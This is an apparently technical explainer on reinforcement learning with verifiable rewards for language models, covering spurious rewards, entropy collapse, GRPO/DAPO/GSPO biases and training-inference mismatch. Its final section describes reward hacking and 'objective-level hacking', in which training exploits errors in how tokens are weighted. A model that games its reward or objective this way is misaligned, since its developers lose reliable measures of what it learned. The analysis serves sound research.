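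*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards the advantages average zero, so without clipping they shouldn't push the model in any direction. Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change, in proportion to its current value. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.8 can rise by 0.16 before the limit takes effect, while one with probability 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

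One such habit in Qwen was writing code as part of its reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose too. The model may not have needed this training to show much of the ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

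*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes the simpler explanation that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in Qwen's training data, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds weaker signs of the same problem in the newer Qwen3-8B, and none in Llama or OLMo.

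In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Peter Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They calculate an upper limit on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes the model more certain of its answers, but that alone doesn't make the answers better. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and QwQ, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. However, they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

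*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination looks like the best explanation for the size of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, since the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Contamination doesn't explain the gains Peter Chen's team found elsewhere.

Some of what RLVR appears to teach is just where to put the answer. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. A higher pass@1 for a Qwen model on MATH-500 is weak evidence of better reasoning unless the gain also appears on newer problems and in other model families.

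### Small models and famous conjectures

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, on problems with known answers. By late 2026, much stronger AI systems were solving previously unsolved problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

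Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Days later, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

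These systems clearly produced mathematics that was not in their training data, so results from small models are a poor guide to the limits of AI. But how much RLVR contributed is not public. The proofs could owe more to better pretraining, reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, or the way the systems search for a proof. A proof checker also makes pass@k a practical measure. If the checker can pick out the one valid proof among thousands of attempts, a system can succeed with a very low pass@1, as long as it still produces the rare attempts that work.

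## Why can training stall or collapse even when the checker is right?

A correct checker ensures only that each attempt gets the right reward. An update can still make the model's attempts too similar, too long, or too short. Because the model learns from its own attempts, these problems can build up over later updates.

### What a failing run looks like

Some runs stall long before they end. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps with an improved version of GRPO. Within the first 1,000 steps, the model's entropy fell almost to zero, meaning it nearly always chose the same next token in a given position. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 peaked at around the same point and then leveled off.

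Other runs collapse. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov, a GRPO variant meant to preserve variety. The model solved 60.8% of MATH-500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000, and its score stayed near zero from then on. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in a box, where the checker reads it, had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Yu, Li and Wu ran each method only once per model size, so it's hard to say how often this happens.

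Reward on the training questions is a poor warning sign. *DAPO* (Qiying Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that this reward rose steadily in most experiments but often had little to do with accuracy on new questions. Answer length is more useful, but it can stagnate or shrink for long stretches of a healthy run, so the researchers read it together with accuracy on held-out questions. They also track entropy, because the model stops exploring when entropy is too low and often produces gibberish and repetition when it is very high.

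In a stalled run, the gradient tends to shrink, so each update moves the model less. Fewer questions contribute to the gradient, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a proof that low entropy itself limits the gradient's size.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning deteriorates before its training metrics do. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about a mathematical proof and then judge it true or false, with a reward that depended only on whether the verdict was right. Shortly before a collapse, the reasoning became odd. In one rollout, the model went back and forth over whether its instructions called for "True" or "True or False", stated with hardly any analysis that the proof contained errors, and correctly answered "False". In the cases the team inspected, severe degradation often followed within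 5 to 10 training steps.

A blind guess is right about half the time on this task, so training regularly rewarded bad reasoning and made it more common. Yang and colleagues used another language model to screen each rollout for repetition, loops and unsupported conclusions, and withheld the reward if it found any. It flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of rollouts in one sampled stretch of training, and manual review put its accuracy at about 96%. The screening added about 20% to the training time and cost roughly $200 over the main run. Screening and a change in how they weighted tokens together kept training stable for more than 300 steps.

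### Groups with nothing to compare

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from groups of rollouts that are all correct or all wrong, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves. If it solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group will be correct 44% of the time. At 99%, the figure is 85%. In *DAPO*, the share of all-correct groups kept rising during training, which left fewer useful questions in each batch and made the gradient smaller and noisier.

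DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and generates more until the batch contains only mixed groups. This takes more rollouts, but it did not make training much slower. The time needed for a batch depends mostly on its longest answers, and the model reached the same accuracy in fewer steps.

Dynamic sampling can't do much for a model that has already collapsed. Around the failure in the Clip-Cov run, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself, since a model that nearly always fails gets almost no signal that could help it recover. If its success rate on the training questions was also 0.2%, only 1.6% of its groups of eight contained a right answer, so the software would have had to generate more than 60 groups for each one it kept.

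### Long answers get a discount

GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token gets −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. Among right answers, the averaging favors shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push.

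Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a length bias. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by the length of each answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both algorithms, the answers under GRPO kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter.

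Liu and colleagues found the same division outside GRPO, in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every training text has the same length and the division is harmless.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a different experiment, in which a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. The bias can also make training unstable. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), training with GRPO's averaging was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same question varied widely in length, but worked well on a distilled model of similar size whose answer lengths varied less.

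DAPO fixes the bias differently, by giving every token in the group the same weight. In a group with the 100-token and 1,000-token answers, each token has a weight of 1/1,100. The long answer then has ten times the total influence of the short one, which can cause other problems.

Yang and colleagues found that GRPO's and DAPO's weighting rules both failed on proof checking. A model can accept a proof in a few words but needs many to explain a flaw. GRPO's rule reinforced the short acceptances until the model wrote almost no reasoning, while DAPO's rule led to longer and more repetitive answers. The researchers settled on a mix of 60% GRPO's weights and 40% DAPO's because it worked. GRPO's rule can therefore make answers shorter overall, rather than longer, when the right answers tend to be short.

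### Extra weight for lopsided groups

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, a lone success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of 0.875, while each success gets 0.5 when four of the eight succeed. With the division, the advantages are 2.65 and 1.0, so the ratio between them rises from 1.75 to 2.65. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

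*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the size of the effect. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) on each question, where p is the success rate, instead of maximizing p. The slope of that function is

1/√(p(1 − p))

This is 2 at a success rate of 50%, about 3 at 12.5% and about 10 at 1%. Raising the success rate by one percentage point therefore counts five times as much on a question the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

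This isn't obviously a fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, criticizes the formula for putting the most weight on questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, and the least on those it gets right about half the time. On easy questions that seems wasteful, since one careless mistake among eight answers gets an advantage of −2.65. On hard questions, a rare success may be just what the model should learn from, and Ge and colleagues argue that the division speeds up convergence. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, so the shorter wrong answers they observed don't show that removing this one helped.

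### The limit on rare tokens

With GRPO's usual clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the next batch of rollouts, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The DAPO team found that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

A rare token, such as a "however" where the model would normally carry on, can start a different approach to a problem. Clipping slows the spread of these tokens even when they lead to right answers, but barely restricts common ones. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, a change called Clip-Higher. Because increases compound, a token whose probability grew by the maximum in every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. DAPO keeps the lower limit because loosening it would let updates push the probability of unlikely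 tokens to zero.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, confirm in theory and in experiments that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit raises it. Developers can therefore use the two settings to control how varied the model's answers are.

Clipping can't be the whole cause of lost variety, though. With only one update per batch, the importance ratios stay near 1, so there is almost nothing to clip. Luo and colleagues trained this way, and their baseline's entropy still fell almost to zero.

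### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, H is 0.69. If they have 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports that GRPO without any countermeasure brought the average down to about 0.06, so that a typical position was about as open as a 99-to-1 choice. At that point the rollouts in a group are often nearly identical, and GRPO has little left to compare.

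Some loss of entropy is just learning, since a model that improves becomes more certain that 96/16 is 6. Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to this trade in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). As *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives it,

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is the model's performance and a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. With made-up constants of a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, performance is 40% at an entropy of 0.5 and 58% at 0.06. The ceiling is 60%, so a run that has reached 0.06 has already made about 90% of the gain it will ever make.

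*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) finds that faster entropy collapse generally leads to worse test results. This need not contradict the formula, which describes what happens within a run, while the Skywork result compares runs. A run that loses its variety early has less time to discover better methods. The report also finds that making more updates from each batch sped up the collapse considerably, while larger batches and groups made little difference.

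Entropy predicts accuracy less reliably than the formula suggests. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms, and the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. The damage appeared in pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries, where GTPO scored 89.6%, GRPO 93.0% and the untrained model 94.8%.

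They also found that failed answers generally had higher entropy than successful ones, even on the same questions. Average entropy may therefore drop only because the model fails less often. Peter Chen and colleagues cite other work that improved performance by deliberately minimizing entropy, and question whether entropy directly affects performance.

### Which tokens narrow the model's choices

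Luo and colleagues trace the loss of entropy to single tokens. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but the effect on entropy depends on how likely the token was. Making a likely token likelier concentrates the probabilities, and making a rare token likelier spreads them out. In wrong answers the effects are reversed. For a small update, the change in entropy is proportional to −A · Φ(p), where A is the advantage, p is the token's probability and

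Φ(p) = p(log p + H) − S, with S = Σ π(v)²(log π(v) + H)

If a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, Φ is about 0.04 for the likely token and −0.36 for the rare one. Rewarding the rare token therefore raises entropy nine times as much as rewarding the likely one lowers it, but the model writes the likely token nine times as often. If the choice of token did not affect whether the answer was right, the two effects would cancel exactly.

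Entropy falls because likely tokens appear in right answers more often than their probability alone would predict. Cui and colleagues describe much the same thing as a covariance between a token's log probability and its advantage. Yu and colleagues used a covariance formula to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints, and it was right in 42 of 44 cases. The fall also reinforces itself, because the model writes rare tokens less and less often, which gives training fewer chances to reward them.

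Because the opposing effects nearly cancel, a small correction should reverse the trend. STARE multiplies the advantages of the least likely 10% of tokens in the right answers by 1.1, but only while the average entropy is below 0.3. Otherwise it uses GRPO unchanged. In the 5,000-step run, entropy stayed near 0.3 and accuracy kept rising to the end. STARE reached 44.2% on AIME 2024 and 23.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 37.1% and 17.7% for the baseline.

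The size of the multiplier mattered little as long as the entropy target was in place. Without the target, even a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the decline in entropy, but with larger values entropy settled too high, and at 2.0 or more it rose uncontrollably. Luo and colleagues also report beating DAPO by several points, but this comparison is less reliable than the one with the baseline because they took most of DAPO's scores from other papers, whose training setups may have differed.

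Older remedies are harder to tune. The traditional one adds a small entropy bonus to the objective. In *CE-GPPO*, a bonus weight of 0.001 slowed the decline, but entropy still ended near 0.06, while a weight of 0.003 made entropy explode and seriously damaged performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two methods from Cui and colleagues that act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to them. The run that fell from 60.8% to 0.2% used Clip-Cov, so protecting entropy doesn't rule out other kinds of collapse.

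### What each part of DAPO added

The DAPO team first trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, which reached only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% for reinforcement learning on the same base model, and the team suspects that DeepSeek's paper omitted important details. They then added their changes one at a time, averaging accuracy over 32 attempts at each question.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
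|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| + Gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 | 3 |
| + Equal weight for every token | 42 | 1 |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

The first change leaves answers that hit the length limit out of the update. Such answers normally count as failures, even if their reasoning was sound and only needed more room. Excluding them added 6 points. The later, gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

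Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain, but each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so it might have added less to plain GRPO. The gains of 1 and 2 points are also smaller than the 3.3 points that a single question contributes on a 30-question test. The team kept the equal token weights mainly because they made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier. The full system reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. DAPO still divides by the standard deviation, so Dr. GRPO's objection to that division applies to it too.

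### Rewarding short answers

DAPO's penalty doesn't affect answers under 16,384 tokens. Other developers reward brevity at every length, since shorter answers take less compute to generate. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how safe this is on Qwen3-1.7B, a model that already wrote long reasoning. Right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. In some runs, the score for wrong answers also depended on length, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used an average of 5,553 tokens per answer.

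| Weight on the length of wrong answers | Accuracy at step 400 (%) | Step 800 (%) | Step 1,200 (%) | Average tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stable run | 88.6 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| 0, collapsed run | 87.8 | 67.8 | 59.6 | 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 1,453 |

Every run that scored wrong answers by length collapsed, and so did one of the two runs that didn't score them that way. Unlike in the Clip-Cov collapse, the answers became too short to reason in. An early warning sign was the share of groups in which all answers got the same reward. In collapsing runs, it was above half about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%.

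Lee and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation. An all-wrong group normally has no effect because its scores are all the same, but if length changes the scores slightly, the division magnifies the difference. In a group of two, wrong answers whose scores differ by only 0.001 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a right answer and a wrong one would get. This would explain why a weight of 0.01 did as much harm as 0.10.

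The magnification is real, but the evidence that it caused the collapses is weaker than the paper suggests. As printed, the formula for these runs penalizes short wrong answers most, which should make wrong answers longer. GRPO-LEAD, a published method also tested in the paper, collapsed too, even though it gives every wrong answer a flat −1 according to the paper's list of formulas. If any run with a brevity bonus had an even chance of collapsing, all three runs with a positive weight would still collapse one time in eight.

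A constant reward for brevity seems risky in itself, since a run rewarded only for accuracy stayed at 88.8%. The paper's remedy, which fits this reading, gives the bonus only to right answers, compares their length with that of recent right answers, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. The model then scored 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens than before training, although its accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

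### Whether to keep the penalty for drifting

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both drop GRPO's β-weighted penalty for moving away from a reference model, even though it seems an obvious safeguard against collapse. The DAPO team argue that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it started. In the Dr. GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues add that the penalty is meant for RLHF, where the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. A fixed checker doesn't have that weakness, and dropping the penalty also saves the memory used by the reference model.

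Some experiments support keeping the penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without it got worse during training when rewards were rare. But these were controlled experiments on models trained from scratch, and the penalty measured drift from the policy that had written the current batch. Such a penalty limits how far the model moves while the software reuses a batch, but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues prove that when a checker is wrong so often that training would drive out right answers completely, any penalty weight β above zero prevents total failure, though the model can still end up very close to it.

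The penalty failed in other experiments. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) added it with a β of 0.001 to a run that trained on badly outdated rollouts. The run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) found that ordinary penalties did not stop a model from narrowing to a few kinds of solution. A β of 1.0 kept the model stable, but only by holding it so close to the reference model that it could hardly improve.

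The usual KL penalty does little to preserve variety because it is large when the model writes things the reference model wouldn't, but small when the model stops writing things the reference model would. Suppose the reference model divides its answers evenly among ten methods and training leaves only one. The KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.0023, while the reward for a right answer is 1.

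Measuring the divergence in the other direction penalizes the model for losing methods, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this can also fail. If one of the ten methods earns at least 0.1 more reward on average than any other, and β is again 0.001, the best policy under the proof's assumptions puts at least 99.1% of its probability on that method. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty can counteract but not change. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more.

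The case for dropping the penalty is fairly good when the checker is reliable and the rollouts are fresh, since a weak penalty does little for variety and a strong one interferes with learning. The penalty is easier to justify when rewards are noisy or the software makes many updates from one batch. Yang and colleagues kept it at 0.05 for proof checking, where some of the training labels were wrong, but they didn't report a run without it.

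## How do delays and rounding errors between generating and training break a run?

GRPO's formula assumes that the importance ratio accounts for any difference between the policy that generated the rollouts and the policy being trained. This is only roughly true in large systems, where one program generates the text and another computes the updates. The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights, and the generating program often runs an older version of the model. Both differences make training off-policy, even when it was designed to be on-policy.

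### Two programs for one model

Generation is slow because every token needs a full pass through the network. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* that it took about 70% of the training time in a run with DAPO's 32-billion-parameter setup. Developers therefore generate rollouts with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which is built to produce text for many requests at once. A separate training program, such as FSDP or Megatron, then computes the updates from the finished answers.

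Mathematically, both programs do the same calculation, but they group and order the additions differently, and computers round as they go. Suppose a program stores every result in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. It adds 1 to 256 and gets 256, because the format can't represent 257. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Real systems keep more precision inside long sums, but small differences remain and pass through dozens of layers.

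Even a single engine can give different results for the same input, because how it groups the calculations may depend on what else it is processing. Special versions of the calculations prevent this, but developers often switch them off for speed, according to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

Most of the differences in probability are small. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, simulated only the last step, which turns raw scores into probabilities, in bfloat16 and in a 32-bit format. The two results for a sampled token differed by at most about 2%. In a full model, the worst cases are much larger. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave a probability of 0, though both used the same weights. They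 changed vLLM to report the probabilities it had actually sampled from and to compute its last layer in 32 bits, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The largest gap tended to be bigger in longer answers.

In many training libraries, the training program recomputes the probabilities of the finished text and uses those in the importance ratio. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, which matches GRPO's formula. But the text came from the inference engine, so recomputing hides the mismatch without correcting for it. Yao and colleagues found that this approach can lead to entropy collapse.

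### Staleness

The rollouts can also be out of date. Some of R1-Zero's rollouts were 15 updates old by the time DeepSeek trained on them. Asynchronous systems add further delay because they keep generating while the training program updates the model. This avoids leaving chips idle until a batch's longest answer is finished. An answer of 30,000 tokens may start under one version of the model and finish several versions later. Some systems load the new weights partway through an answer, so different versions write different parts of it.

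Zheng and colleagues separate the two problems by splitting each token's importance ratio:

(current model, training program) / (old model, inference engine) = (old model, training program) / (old model, inference engine) × (current model, training program) / (old model, training program)

The first factor on the right is the mismatch between programs, and the second is staleness. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.200, and the training program gives it 0.202 with the same weights. After a few updates, the training program gives it 0.222. The factors are 1.01 and 1.10, and their product is 1.11. The training library verl tracks three policies to treat the two factors separately.

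### A ratio of 1.001 over 10,000 tokens

The exact importance ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. For a 10,000-token answer, the product is about 22,000 if every token has a ratio of 1.001, and about 1/22,000 if every token has a ratio of 0.999.

This is the worst case, where all the differences are in the same direction. If each ratio is 1.001 or 0.999 at random, the differences mostly cancel, and the product is usually within about 10% of 1. Rounding errors are closer to the random case. Staleness is more likely to shift the ratios in one direction, because training makes the tokens of rewarded answers more probable.

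Sequence-level correction multiplies the whole answer's update by the exact product. This makes the update unbiased, meaning right on average, but its variance can be enormous. A standard way to measure this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one answer in a batch of 512 has a weight of 22,000 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 1.05, so the software is learning from roughly one answer.

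Token-level correction, which GRPO uses, multiplies each token's update by that token's own ratio, here 1.001. The variance is far smaller, but now there is a bias. The weight corrects for how the policy chose this token, and ignores the fact that a different policy also wrote everything before it. Zheng and colleagues show when this is acceptable. If a token's ratio is 1 + δ, then

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δₙ) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

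as long as the δs are small enough to ignore their products. Token-level correction amounts to using the right-hand side. For 100 tokens at 1.001 the exact value is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. For 10,000 tokens the exact value is 22,000 and the approximation is 11.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a compromise from Alibaba's Qwen team, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced in July 2025. They argue that since the reward belongs to the whole answer, the correction should too. To keep it from exploding, they take a root that depends on the answer's length:

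s = (π_new(answer) / π_old(answer))^(1/number of tokens)

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that this is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example, it reduces the ratio from 22,000 to 1.001. GSPO also clips whole answers instead of individual tokens, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 in the original experiments. A rewarded answer with a ratio of 1.001 exceeds the upper limit, so it has no effect on the update.

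The Qwen team compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model. GSPO reached higher training accuracy and benchmark scores for the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

GSPO has low variance, but its ratio is no longer the correct importance weight, so it is biased too. It can also miss large changes in individual tokens. If one token in a 10,000-token response becomes ten times as likely and the rest stay the same, s rises only to 1.0002, which is within the clipping limits. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that giving every token the same ratio obscures which tokens mattered, and that such tight clipping may slow learning.

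GSPO seems to help mainly by discarding answers that have drifted too far, and using the ratio to weight the remaining answers may matter little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that kept the clipping of whole answers but removed the weights. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, as expected when most answers that survive the clipping have weights within 0.04% of 1.

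The case against token-level correction has also weakened. In July the GSPO paper called GRPO's objective "ill-posed", because one sampled token can't correct for a difference between two whole distributions. In December another paper with the same first author, Zheng, defended token-level correction as a good approximation when mismatch and staleness are both small. In its experiments, a basic algorithm with token-level correction was the most stable option tested when each batch was used for only one update.

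### Capping the correction

Truncated importance sampling is the most common fix for the mismatch between programs. It multiplies each token's update by

min(π_train / π_generate, C)

where C is a cap such as 2. If the training program gives a token 0.3 and the inference engine gave it 0.2, the weight is 1.5. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, the true ratio is 90, but the token counts only double. If the inference engine gave a token a probability near 1 and the training program puts it near 0, the weight is almost 0 and the token has practically no effect. The cap brings back some bias in exchange for lower variance.

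Yao and colleagues compared truncated importance sampling with several alternatives on GSM8K, using a model with half a billion parameters, and it was the only one that worked consistently. Without the cap, large ratios amplified the noise in the updates and could crash the run. Truncated importance sampling also improved training on the 32-billion-parameter DAPO setup, but it made little difference in a 1.5-billion-parameter run where the generation and training programs already agreed closely. Yao and colleagues say the mismatch may be negligible on easy tasks such as GSM8K.

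Truncated importance sampling also allowed faster generation. Storing a model's weights as 8-bit numbers speeds up the inference engine but widens the gap between it and the training program, and without a correction the trained model gets worse. On the 32-billion-parameter setup, 8-bit generation matched 16-bit generation when both used the correction.

The same correction works less well on staleness. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on the arithmetic game Countdown for 40 steps. In one setting the generator used 8-bit numbers but always had the latest weights, and in another it used 16-bit numbers but kept the original weights throughout. The table gives percentage accuracy on 64 test problems after training. The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with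 an up-to-date 16-bit generator.

| Correction | 8-bit generator | Stale generator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Both corrections | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Score centering removes a side effect of training on another policy's text. When a model trains on its own text and every possible next token has the same advantage, the updates from those tokens cancel out on average. When another policy generated the text, the updates leave a remainder that pulls the model toward that policy's probabilities if the advantage is positive and away from them if it is negative. Score centering calculates this remainder and subtracts it.

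That was enough for the 8-bit generator, but no correction came close to 46.5% with the stale generator. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the two problems changed during training. The rounding differences stayed about the same size, so a fixed correction could deal with them. Staleness grew, because each biased update moved the model further from the generator's weights and made the next update more biased. Their method therefore gives the generator fresh weights whenever the effective sample size drops below half. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this prevented collapses that correcting single tokens had not. These were short runs with small models and an extreme delay, but the advice to refresh the generator before the importance weights become extreme seems sound.

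### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In each layer, a small component called the router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

In an ordinary (dense) model, a small rounding difference at a layer's input usually causes a small difference at its output. A router can turn it into a large one. If the two candidates for the last expert slot score 0.2501 and 0.2499, a change of 0.0003 in one score can send the token through the other expert, which has different weights. Later routers then receive different inputs and may switch experts too.

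Updates also change which experts the model chooses. The GSPO paper reports that after a single update to Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text were different. These changes make the token ratios swing widely, and GRPO did not converge normally on this model without an additional fix.

The fix was routing replay, in which the software records which experts processed each token and uses them again when computing the update. Zheng and colleagues compare two versions. One replays the choices the training program makes with the old weights, which reduces the effect of staleness. The other replays the choices the inference engine made during generation, which also reduces the mismatch between the two programs.

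Both versions of replay update a slightly different model from the one that will run later, because the later model will choose its own experts. Replaying the inference engine's choices causes some of this bias from the first update on a batch, but replaying the training program's choices doesn't affect that update because the weights haven't changed yet. Zheng and colleagues write in the GSPO paper that replay also takes extra memory and communication and may limit what the model can learn.

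The December experiments used a 30-billion-parameter MoE model and hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When the team made several updates from each batch, training needed both clipping and routing replay to stay stable. Once training was stable, models that started from different rounds of fine-tuning reached similar performance.

### Objective-level hacking

In MoE models, the mismatch between the two programs can grow during training, even though they share their weights at every step. It should be a fixed property of the software, and it was roughly constant for Li and colleagues. Dong and colleagues, at Peking University and Alibaba, published an explanation for the growth in February 2026.

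They call the cause objective-level hacking. In reward hacking, a model exploits a faulty checker. In objective-level hacking the checker is right, but errors in how much each token counts change the formula that training maximizes. Ignoring clipping, the objective becomes approximately

actual objective = intended objective + Σ Cov(X, 1/ρ)

where X is a token's contribution to the intended objective and ρ is its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the inference engine. The covariance is positive when tokens with a high X tend to be ones that the inference engine rates more highly than the training program does. Training can raise the total by strengthening that coincidence, which pulls the two programs further apart.

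Dong and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B with DAPO's math problems, making four updates from each batch. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens. Adding truncated importance sampling to GRPO improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and made the mismatch grow much more slowly, though it didn't stop the growth. This correction changes how much each token counts but doesn't change the inference engine, so the result suggests that the growth comes partly from the model's weights.

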